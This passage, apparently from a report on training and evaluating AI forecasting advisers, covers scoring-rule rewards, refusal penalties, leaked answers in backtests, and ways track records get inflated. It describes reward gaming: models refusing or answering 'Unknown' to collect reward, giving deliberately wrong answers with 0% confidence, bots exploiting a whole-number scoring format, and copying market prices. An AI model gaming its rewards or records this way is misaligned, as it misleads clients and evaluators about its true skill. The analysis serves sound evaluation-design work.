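### Choosing among proper rules

Once the trainer drops the division, the model's best answer under every strictly proper score is the honest probability. The scores still differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of error, and a model trained for a limited time will first correct the errors its score penalizes most.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five different proper scoring rules. They trained on 7,076 questions about news events and tested on 965 others. The rules were the Brier, log and spherical scores and two from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

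| Rule used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

A forecaster who ignored the test questions and gave each one a 27% chance of Yes, the rate in the training set, would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the best trained models beat it by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage.

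Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it gives the model almost no training signal for correcting low forecasts. Reporting 15% for an event with a 5% chance worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, as does reporting 55% for an event with a 45% chance. Beta(8,8) penalizes the second error roughly 300 times as heavily as the first. Fewer than 30% of the questions resolved Yes, so many of the forecasts that needed correcting were probably low.

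The differences among the other four rules are too small to rank them. The main comparison used one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs three times each, the Brier-trained models scored between 0.164 and 0.168, a wider range than the gap between the best and worst of those four rules. A real difference is more likely in calibration, where the three log-trained models had errors of 0.031, 0.034 and 0.063, and the three Brier-trained models had errors of 0.059, 0.065 and 0.073. A statistical breakdown of the errors in the repeated runs also showed that the Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less random variation. If that holds for other models, a client who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier reward, and a client who acts on one forecast might prefer the log reward.

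Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training and whose software generated the questions. This is a reason for caution about the overall improvement, but less so about the comparison of rules, because the company has no obvious reason to favor one rule.

### What a refusal must cost

A model sometimes fails to give a usable probability because it declines to answer, reaches its length limit or writes nonsense. The trainer has to assign that output a reward, and if the reward is too high, refusing earns the model more than forecasting.

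Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score. An honest forecast of an event with chance q has an expected reward of −q(1 − q), which is never above 0 and never below −0.25. The price of a refusal then determines when refusing pays:

| Reward for a refusal | A refusal beats an honest forecast when the chance is |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything except 0% or 100% |
| −0.09 | between 10% and 90% |
| −0.25 | never (it ties at 50%) |
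| −1 | never, and no forecast can score lower |

A human forecaster could use these same thresholds to decide which questions to skip, but would have to work them out or find them by chance over many seasons. Training searches for them automatically. If a refusal scored 0 and replaced the 20% forecast in the earlier group of four, its advantage would be +0.175 even when the event happened, compared with only +0.085 for the good 70% forecast. The model would therefore learn to refuse faster than it learned to forecast.

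Giving refusals a reward of −0.25 could teach a model to refuse before it learns to say 50%. An honest forecast always has an expected reward at least that high, but a model early in training isn't giving honest forecasts, and GRPO compares a refusal with whatever the model currently says. If it says 90% for events that happen half the time, its expected reward is −0.41, so refusing is a clear improvement. A reward of −1 for refusing avoids this.

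Trainers have mostly chosen the harshest penalty for missing forecasts. Turtel and colleagues (2025) scored a missing forecast as −1 during training and as 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast, during testing. FutureWorld also uses −1. The comparison of five rules varies the penalty by rule, with −1 for the Brier and beta rewards, −8 for the log reward and 0 for the spherical reward. The spherical score runs from 0 to 1 with higher being better, so 0 is its worst value, but 0 is the best possible score on the Brier or log reward.

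The log score has no lower bound, because a forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity. The researchers therefore limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes the worst valid score about −6.9, and set the penalty for unusable answers just below that, at −8. The penalties worked, since unusable answers were at most 0.27% of the total under any rule in that experiment.

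A penalty of 1 for refusing to forecast eliminates useful refusals along with the others, as does giving human forecasters the maximum error for a blank. For a client who wants only judgments made with at least 90% confidence, the trainer could set the penalty at 0.09 instead, ideally once the model is well calibrated.

### Refusals in disguise

Open-ended questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, allow a subtler kind of refusal. The model gives one answer and its confidence in that answer. If the reward is only minus the Brier score of the confidence, the model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

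*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. An answer with a chance p of being right, given with confidence p, then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its honest confidence. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, this training gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training that rewarded only correct answers, at almost the same accuracy.

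The proof requires a score with a worst possible value, which the log score lacks. With the log score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

Even the corrected reward can be too weak on hard questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used it to train forecasting models on questions generated from the news. The model answered "Unknown", with a confidence near zero, about 40% of the time. Adding a second point for correct answers reduced this to about 4%. The expected rewards show why:

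| Chance that the answer is right | Minus the Brier score only | One point for being right | Two points for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("Unknown") | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If a correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 more on average than "Unknown". That difference is easily lost in the random variation among a few sampled answers, so training can fail to teach the model to guess even though the reward favors guessing. A second point for a correct answer makes the difference 11 times as large. It doesn't distort the stated confidence, because the extra point depends only on the answer.

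### What the choice of data teaches

A model also learns regularities in the training questions that no one intended to teach. The simplest is how often the answer is Yes. In the five-rule comparison, the Yes rate was 27.0% in training and 28.5% in the test, and the trained models moved many of their forecasts downward. In the error breakdown, roughly 60% of the improvement for both the log- and Brier-trained models came from a smaller systematic bias, meaning better average probability levels rather than better information about particular events.

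That part of the improvement may not carry over to other questions. Suppose a client's questions resolve Yes half the time. On a question where the evidence is evenly balanced, a model that has learned the 27% rate might forecast 27% instead of 50%, which raises its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.30.

Collecting only settled questions also raises the share of Yes answers, because questions that settle early mostly settle as Yes. Turtel and colleagues (2025) removed this effect from their test set by using only questions that were due to close by the time they collected the data. They don't describe a similar filter for the training questions.

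The second regularity is the time horizon. The five-rule comparison used horizons of seven to 90 days, and half of AlphaBet's training forecasts were for events at most eight days away. Neither model was trained on the two- or three-year questions a client might ask about AI. The choice of dates matters even within short horizons. A version of AlphaBet trained on one date per event scored 0.334, compared with 0.313 for the version trained on several, though both received the same amount of training. The gap was 0.036 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead and under 0.01 for those within three days.

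The form of the training task also matters. Chandak and colleagues found that training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve a model's forecasts on Yes/No questions from Metaculus. They also gave the model a fixed set of articles for each question. When Ye and colleagues reproduced that method with GLM-4.5-Air and then let the model search for itself, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its score on Forecast-Dojo got slightly worse, from 0.366 to 0.383, although it improved on another benchmark. This was a rival team's version of the method, and converting one answer and a confidence into probabilities for every outcome may have hurt the score. Still, the model had no reason to learn how to search, because it never had to look for evidence in training.

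If the prompt includes an accurate market price, the forecasts closest to it will usually have the highest advantage, and the model will learn to copy the price. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a searching agent with the market-price tools hidden, so that it can earn a reward only through research and prior knowledge. It also keeps only questions whose price was between 10% and 90% at the cutoff, which removes those the crowd considered nearly certain either way. As a result, the model may get little practice with events that really do have a 2% chance.

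Leaked outcomes do the most damage. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the material the model is given from leaks through its earlier training, when it may have read about the outcome. Either way, the training rewards extreme confidence based on knowledge the model won't have when it makes real forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had generated and selected contained the answer, even though their instructions had forbidden it. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Removing the leaks made the training useful, and 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than 30,000 from which only the leaks had been removed.

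Reusing questions can also leak outcomes. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed the model each question only once, in date order, because it would begin to memorize outcomes on a second pass.

Wrong outcomes do less harm, but they push forecasts toward 50%. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5% for their automated system. If 5% of the outcomes in the training data are wrong at random, a question with a 2% chance of Yes will be labeled Yes 6.8% of the time, and a model trained with a proper score will learn to forecast 6.8%.

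Outcome-based training with careful data has produced large gains. Future-as-Label trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, and the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 Metaculus questions and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated ones. Qwen3-235B, with seven times as many parameters and no forecasting training, scored 0.211 and 0.226. All four authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, but people outside the company wrote the Metaculus questions. Before training, Qwen3-32B did hardly better than saying 50% every time, so a stronger model would probably have gained less.

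## What a record shows once an AI adviser has been trained on it

Training on forecast scores can clearly improve a language model's record, but people disagree about what the better record proves. On the optimistic view, a model can raise its scores only by learning to forecast. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence". Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds argue in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that accurate forecasts of unknown outcomes are a sign of real capability, because the answers can't have been in a model's training data. Gains on held-out questions, which trainers use only for testing, support this view. Qwen3-32B, for example, improved on Metaculus questions that it had not trained on. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research on AI forecasters, the trained model later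 ranked first in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live benchmark.

Skeptics answer that training improves whatever raises the score, including habits that only work on one kind of question or one scoring format. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one such habit in its tournaments for AI forecasting programs, or bots. Some questions asked for a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but the site scored the answers on a continuous scale. Some makers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making their forecasts any better. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the trick. Bots gained from it even though the events were real and still in the future, so "ungameable" is too strong.

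Metaculus also tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the crowd's. The new prompt beat the old one on that measure. In a live tournament in the fall of 2025, the new prompt scored +2.76 per question and the old one scored +4.71, over about 350 questions. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the gain on the tuned measure clearly didn't carry over.

I think gains on held-out questions are good evidence of gains on further questions from the same source. How strong that evidence is for a client's own questions depends on how the maker chose the version, the questions and the dates.

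### The luck of the best version

Developers usually try many versions of an adviser, with different training data, penalties or prompts, and publish the best one's score. Suppose 20 versions are equally skilled and luck gives each average score a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 0.019, better than that version's true skill warrants. That is more than the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market on ForecastBench.

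| Equally skilled versions tried | Average luck of the best one (Brier score) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.030 |

The effect of luck grows slowly with the number of versions, and four times as many questions would halve every figure in the table. The relevant standard error covers only luck that the versions don't share, since an easy set of questions helps them all equally. By the earlier bound for two forecasters on the same questions, this standard error is at most 0.01 on 50 questions and 0.005 on 200, for versions whose forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points.

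Choosing the version with the best score is still sensible, because versions usually differ in skill as well as luck. If skill varies across versions as much as luck does, about half of the winner's lead comes from skill. But luck inflates the winning score, so the maker should test the winner again on new questions and quote that result instead.

Public benchmarks have the same problem when teams can submit many entries. ForecastBench accepts new entries every two weeks. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that three entries from one company, Torchcast, held the top places on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only the dataset questions. If the three share models and research, they also share luck, so their success is closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The site also accepts anonymous entries, so outsiders can't always tell how many a team has submitted.

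In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), a superforecaster warns that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This is a good objection to a single entry that narrowly passes the human score, but a weaker one to the July results, in which 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Luck could still explain many of those rankings if the entries make similar forecasts. Luck also remains a plausible explanation on market questions, since Dominus found no entry that significantly beat the market after correcting for 527 tests.

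A client can ask how many versions the maker tested before publishing. If 20 equally skilled versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### When the adviser's maker writes the questions

An adviser who proposes or words the questions can fill the record with predictable ones. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No, because bodies like the European Union work slowly. Suppose a record contains 100 such questions and three resolve Yes. An adviser who says 3% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.029, although each question sounds important and concerns a real future event.

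Language models now make it easy to write questions in bulk. Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch built a system in which web-searching agents turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions. Other agents rated whether each question was good, whether it was unambiguous and whether an agent could resolve it later. Keeping only questions with the top rating on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine. Another agent made a quick forecast of each question to catch trivial ones. The researchers had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were few.

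Outside forecasters then rated a sample of 149 questions, accepting 112, calling 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 12 as flawed. (The paper says 122 accepted, but its percentages and total fit only 112.) Another expert resolved a sample of 100 questions by hand and judged that three should have been annulled, meaning thrown out as unresolvable. The automatic resolver caught only one of those three. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus.

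These checks are thorough, and few question writers publish anything similar. But one in six of the rated questions was trivial or uninteresting despite getting the top grade from an agent, so automatic filters alone can't keep easy questions out of a record.

A follow-up by the same company, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), suggests that bad questions also make a forecaster look more accurate. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues applied stricter filters to the same set and removed 82 questions that were ambiguous, at risk of a wrong resolution, or answerable before they were asked. On the remaining 1,417 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score was 0.138, worse than its 0.134 on the full set. By my calculation, it averaged roughly 0.065 on the removed questions, about half its score on the full set.

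The share of questions that resolve Yes also affects scores, as it did in the comparison of five training rewards. Of the 1,499 questions, 29% resolved Yes, while the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. Lowering all of a model's forecasts by the gap between its average forecast and 29% would improve its Brier score by between 0.006 and 0.016. The largest improvement is about the size of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5. The gain would carry over to Metaculus, where 67% of Yes/No questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament resolved No.

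Metaculus runs two-week contests of about 60 questions that software writes and resolves, so that developers can test their bots quickly (Metaculus, 2026). It expects the results to be noisier than those of its main tournaments, which use questions from its own site and others made specially for them.

### Precise where scored, vague elsewhere

Training an AI adviser on forecast scores rewards only its forecasts, but most advice is prose. The adviser might therefore become precise on questions that somebody will score and vague on everything else.

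Liptay and colleagues describe a forecast that could be scored because it was a number. In October 2025 the union of Nigerian university lecturers was on a two-week warning strike, and the question was whether it would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days before the end of the year. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gave a probability of 72%, relying on a union leader's statement that the next phase would be total. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement. The agent's Brier score was 0.52, while a stronger forecasting system that had given 30% scored 0.09. If the agent had written that there was a serious risk of escalation, nobody could have scored the forecast, because that phrase fits both 30% and 72%.

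There seems to be no direct evidence that training on forecast scores makes a model's other advice vaguer. The survey by Xu and colleagues couldn't have found any, because it excludes commentary without a scorable forecast. Metaculus requires bots to publish their reasoning with each forecast but scores only the forecast.

Selection is a more plausible cause of vague advice than training, which doesn't obviously favor vagueness because unscored advice gets no reward either way. If clients drop advisers after a clear mistake, those who remain will tend to be the ones who rarely make specific predictions. The effect would be easy to measure by comparing the adviser's written reports from before and after training and counting what share of the claims about the future come with a date and a probability.

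### How backtests leak the answer

A forecast about next year can't be scored until next year, so developers often publish backtests instead. In a backtest, the model gets only information from before some past date and forecasts events that have since happened. Most training data are built the same way, so a model can pick up bad habits from flaws in the method, and the same flaws can keep the test from revealing them.

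The answer can leak through logic alone, as with the question about a civil war in Sudan that could settle early only as Yes. In another test set, Paleka and colleagues judged at least 10% of the questions trivial for similar reasons. If a forecaster who would otherwise average 0.150 can deduce 10% of the answers with certainty, the average improves to 0.135, a gain as large as the gap between many leading models.

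Date-limited searches leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to earlier months. One result dated January highlighted the prize. Deleting pages that mention later events is not enough, because the ranking also reflects what people learned later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

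A model may have information from after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it did not know when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

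In 2025, Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,100 web pages for each question and let agents search only those, so they couldn't find later information that way. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, still appeared to use knowledge of later events on questions from October 2025. Past questions are therefore useful only for testing models whose training data end before the questions were asked. An experiment cited in *AI Forecasting in 2026* found that asking a newer model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well.

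Backtests can also include questions that nobody would have asked in advance. One set generated from news reports included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of that set was similarly overspecific, though they call this judgment subjective. A model can learn that such a strange question probably exists because the event happened, which is useless for real forecasting.

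They don't claim to have shown that these flaws inflated any particular result, but at least one prominent claim has held up poorly. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that a language model had beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. *AI Forecasting in 2026* points out that the model beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts did not receive. Without it, the model scored 0.0999. An informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

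### Why short questions about AI progress are a weak test

It is easy to generate many short-term questions about AI progress, such as whether a certain company will lead a ranking at the end of the month or whether the best score on a benchmark will pass 80% by June. Many have an answer close to "no change", and many others follow a trend that anyone can see on a chart. Metaculus's standard bot prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is good advice for a monthly question, but clients often want an adviser to tell them when the status quo will end.

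Metaculus's seasonal contests between bots and professional forecasters are an example. In the table, a score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
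| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025, someone extrapolating from the first four results would have expected another clear win for the professionals. The gap nearly disappeared instead.

A good short-term record can hardly show who would foresee such a break. Suppose the true chance of a break is 10% every month. One adviser forecasts 10% each month, and a second, who expects the trend to continue, forecasts 2%. There is a 28% chance that no break occurs in the first 12 months, in which case the overconfident second adviser has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0004 against 0.01. If exactly one break occurs, the first adviser is only slightly ahead, with 0.077 against 0.080.

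Liptay and colleagues found related weaknesses in the Claude Opus 4.6 agent. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of its worst forecasts and judged that 24 contained significant errors of strategic reasoning. The agent sometimes stuck to a historical rate after something had disrupted the process behind it. In other cases it misjudged political and business leaders' incentives, or whether they would do what they said. Because the sample included only poor forecasts, it doesn't show how common these errors are, but an adviser on AI companies and governments would need to avoid them.

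The strategic questions resolve too late to correct the record. If a client asks whether AI systems will be able to run most of a software department in three years, the answer will be known only after the client has acted and the maker has replaced the model several times. Training can't easily make up for this. Paleka and colleagues explain that a model trained on events in date order has already learned about everything up to the previous event when it reaches the next one, so it practices only short-range forecasting.

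### Testing a trained adviser on new questions

The best protection against leaked answers is to write the questions after the maker has frozen the model. ForecastBench comes close to this by publishing its 500 questions at midnight and requiring forecasts within 24 hours. Metaculus opens a new question to bots every two hours and closes it after an hour and a half, but it allows makers to update their bots during the season. In its 2024 rules, Metaculus suggested that makers not test a bot on open or upcoming questions, because updating a bot to do well on them is "effectively having a human in the loop". A season's record may therefore partly reflect the maker's work on the bot between questions. Metaculus's own bots stay the same all season, so each record comes from a single system. Even then, a client who buys next year's version is relying on the previous version's record.

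Someone other than the adviser should assign the questions, and some should be on a topic that the maker left out of training. The maker of an adviser on AI progress could train one copy without any AI questions, then test that copy on AI questions. If training improved the Brier score by 0.03 on other topics but only 0.01 on AI, then 0.01 is the better guess for a subject the adviser has never practiced. The maker can still train the final version on everything. Published tests of this kind seem to be rare or nonexistent. They would be useful because, in one case, training on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on Yes/No questions.

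The test should also use at least one score that the training did not reward. This catches tricks that work on only one scoring format, like the whole-number forecasts, but it won't reveal leaks or easy questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration. For a forecaster that does well on all three, they also recommend reporting a measure of its advantage over others, such as market profits. Calibration alone is a poor test. Among four agents that Liptay and colleagues tested, the one running Grok 4.20 was the best calibrated but the least accurate, with a Brier score of 0.165 against 0.131 for Claude Opus 4.6.

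Finally, the organizer should limit the number of entries. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user, but the summer 2026 tournament still had 274 bots, so luck still affects the top score. For its comparison with humans, Metaculus therefore picks the ten best bots on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compares those bots with the professionals on questions that both answered.

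In spring 2026, Metaculus drew the shared questions at random from those it was about to give the bots. Ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. The score for each question was 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The summer result of −0.26 therefore means the bots' probability was typically about 0.3% lower than the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, it was 18% lower.

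Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. If Metaculus chose the ten best bots as it had in the spring, this is good evidence that the chosen bots were skilled, because luck on one set of questions would not have carried over to another.

The near-tie is uncertain. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to +2.37 on 99 questions, and narrowing it to one point either way would take about 1,300 questions. The results also varied by question type. Metaculus (2026) found that in the spring the bots lost by 2.51 points on Yes/No questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions but won by 3.47 on numerical questions. So the professionals led by about 2.8 points across the 72 questions of the first two types. The samples are small, but the bots' lead on numerical questions could partly reflect their greater control over the shape of a forecast. The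 bots may also have had slightly fresher news than professionals who answered early.

Most of the leading bots used general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 with added research tools, so their near-tie with the professionals is weak evidence about the effects of training on forecast scores. The same test would show how an adviser trained on those scores compares with good human forecasters over the next few months, on questions that neither the adviser nor its maker chose.

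## Setting up and checking a record: one example scored four ways

Four forecasters given the same ten questions can rank differently when only the scoring changes. Suppose the questions are about AI progress, and each is open for ten days and then resolves.

Five questions are easy, such as whether a leading company will withdraw its main model within the ten days. Each has a true chance of 5%, and the crowd forecasts 10%. The other five are hard, such as whether a model due out on day ten will top a benchmark. For the first five days the true chance is 50%, and the crowd agrees. Then news, such as leaked test results, moves the true chance to 90% or 10%, but the crowd moves only to 80% or 20%.

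- The honest forecaster gives the true chance on every question from day one and updates when the news arrives.
- The easy-question forecaster gives the true chance on the five easy questions and skips the hard ones.
- The late forecaster gives the true chance on all ten questions, but only on day ten.
- The copier enters the crowd forecast every day.

The expected Brier score is again q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q the true chance. The gain is the crowd's expected score minus the forecaster's.

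| | True chance | Score for the true chance | Score for the crowd forecast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, any day | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 + 0.05² = 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Hard question, days 1–5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hard question, days 6–10 | 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.1² = 0.10 | 0.01 |

These numbers are enough to calculate four versions of each forecaster's record. The last row adds someone who forecasts like the honest forecaster but answers only the hard questions.

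| | Average Brier score of last forecasts | Average Brier score over days with a forecast | Total gain over the crowd, zero when absent | Gain per answered question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0688 | 0.1088 | 0.0375 | 0.00375 |
| Easy questions only | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |
| Last day only | 0.0688 | 0.0688 | 0.0063 | 0.0006 |
| Copier | 0.0750 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard questions only | 0.0900 | 0.1700 | 0.0250 | 0.005 |

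### Why the order changes

If only the last forecast on each question counts, the honest forecaster averages 0.0475 on the easy questions and 0.09 on the hard ones, or 0.0688 overall. The late forecaster gets the same score, because both give the same forecasts on day ten. The easy-question forecaster has the best score, 0.0475, because they skip the hard questions.

Averaging over the days when a forecast was standing worsens the honest forecaster's score, because the hard questions now include five days scored at 0.25. Those questions average 0.17, which brings the overall score to 0.1088. The late forecaster's score stays the same, since those forecasts stood for only one day. Answering early worsened the honest forecaster's score by 0.04, more than ten times the margin over the copier.

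The honest forecaster has the highest total gain. Each of the five easy questions adds 0.0025. Each hard question adds 0.005, because the gain of 0.01 applies on half the days. The late forecaster gets these daily gains on one day in ten, so their total is half the easy-question forecaster's.

Dividing each total by the number of questions answered puts the hard-question forecaster first, although the honest forecaster did equally well on those five questions and also beat the crowd on five more. When Metaculus first ranked people by average peer score, it found that the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Finally, it added imaginary questions, scored at zero, to bring anyone with fewer than 40 up to 40. Adding them up to a total of ten in this example would cut the hard-question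 forecaster's average to 0.0025 and put the honest forecaster first again. After 40 questions, though, a Metaculus forecaster can still protect a good average by being choosy about which questions to answer.

Rankings can change even more in real comparisons. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared methods of forecasting demand on an online marketplace. The company's existing method ranked second of 19 at forecasting the market total but 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers.

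### How often luck reverses the result

The total gain ranks the four correctly only on average. Call it a surprise when an easy event happens or a hard question resolves against the news. The honest forecaster's total works out to

0.1125 − 0.1 × (number of surprises)

There is a 46% chance of no surprises, a 37% chance of one and a 17% chance of two or more. Two surprises make the total negative and put the copier ahead. The easy-question forecaster beats the honest one whenever a single hard question goes against the news, which happens 41% of the time.

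So ten questions are far too few. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, says it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. With 100 questions in the same mix, the honest forecaster beats the copier about 93% of the time, and with 200, about 97%. Real questions are often related, so a real record would need more questions.

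### Seven choices, in order

Someone setting up a track record for an AI adviser can settle the rules in the order below, because later choices depend on earlier ones. Each rule prevents some ways of inflating the record but not others.

1. Someone other than the adviser's maker should write the questions and assign all of them, because the mix largely determines the score. With nine easy questions and one hard one, the honest forecaster's last forecasts would average 0.052 instead of 0.069. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, who test AI agents on prediction-market questions, drop markets priced below 10% or above 90% and markets that close within 48 hours. They also keep at most one question per real-world event. The easy questions in the example, at 10%, would just have qualified. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) asks anyone publishing a dated forecast about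 AI to name the benchmark and its version, and a question writer should do the same. The maker can still train the adviser on the writer's earlier questions and learn their patterns.

2. A blank should score zero gain, and the total should be divided by the number of questions assigned, so that skipping never raises the figure. Counting each missing day as a 50% forecast on the plain Brier scale gives a stranger ranking. The honest forecaster still leads with 0.109, but the copier comes second with 0.113, ahead of the easy-question forecaster (0.149) and the late one (0.232). Zero gain leaves the adviser free to avoid any question where it expects to do worse than the crowd. The client can prevent that by requiring an answer to every question.

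3. The client should decide which days count before the questions open. Averaging over the planned life of each question suits a client who may consult the adviser at any time. It also rewards speed: two-thirds of the honest forecaster's total came from the crowd's slow reaction to news, and a program that checks the news every hour can collect such gains with no foresight. If only day five counted, the honest and easy-question forecasters would tie at 0.0125, because until the news came nobody knew more than the crowd about the hard questions. A client who must act once, early, should use a fixed moment like that. The average must also run to the planned end. Tao and colleagues instead average over only the forecasts they collect before a question settles, though their questions last two weeks at most, which limits the harm.

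4. The comparison should be the best public price at the moment of the forecast, because a copier of that price then gains nothing, whereas copying pays in a comparison with the average forecaster. Metaculus stopped comparing people with the crowd forecast partly because most of them scored below zero and found it demoralizing, which is no concern with a program. The remaining tactic is to move the price. An adviser who pushed the crowd from 10% to 25% on an easy question would raise its gain there from 0.0025 to 0.04. Sempere and Lawsen recount a 2017 case in which a dubious poll of a Michigan Senate race cut the price of a bet on the sitting senator from 78 cents to as low as 63, though the pollster may have wanted attention more than money. Competing advisers also have a reason to keep useful information to themselves. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen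 that they commented less after realizing this.

5. The adviser should see the price, because a program that can search the web will probably find it anyway. Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks score the edge over the crowd, which makes it safe to hand the model past prices openly. In one experiment by Tao and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash saw the market's quotes and kept about half of its disagreement with them. Its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Copying remains possible, and a score of zero can rank surprisingly high. All five models in that study did worse than the market, so a copier would have beaten every one of them.

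6. Any payment should rise in a straight line with the total gain, including below zero. If the highest total took the whole prize, the honest forecaster would win only about 58% of the time against the other three, and all four would have a reason to gamble. A fee with a floor at zero also encourages gambling, since the maker keeps the gains and the client absorbs the losses. The cost is an unpredictable budget, which Sempere and Lawsen point out makes a related scheme unattractive to funders. If the maker also trains the adviser on the score, the client should pay only for held-out questions. None of this restrains a maker who cares more about the publicity of a top rank than about the fee.

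7. The record should include every forecast with its date, published before the outcomes are known, so that outsiders can check it. ForecastBench releases each entrant's forecasts a day after the deadline, according to Bastani and colleagues, and this is what allowed Dominus to recompute the leaderboard. For an AI adviser, the record should also name the search tool. Tao and colleagues found that switching the search service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by 0.027. Makers can still enter several versions under different names and advertise the luckiest. Dominus, matching by name, could link only 106 of the leaderboard's 273 rows to their forecast files.

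### Warning signs in someone else's record

Often the record already exists and the client had no say in the rules. In that case, it helps to ask for the full list of forecasts, with their dates and the crowd forecast on each date, and look for a few patterns.

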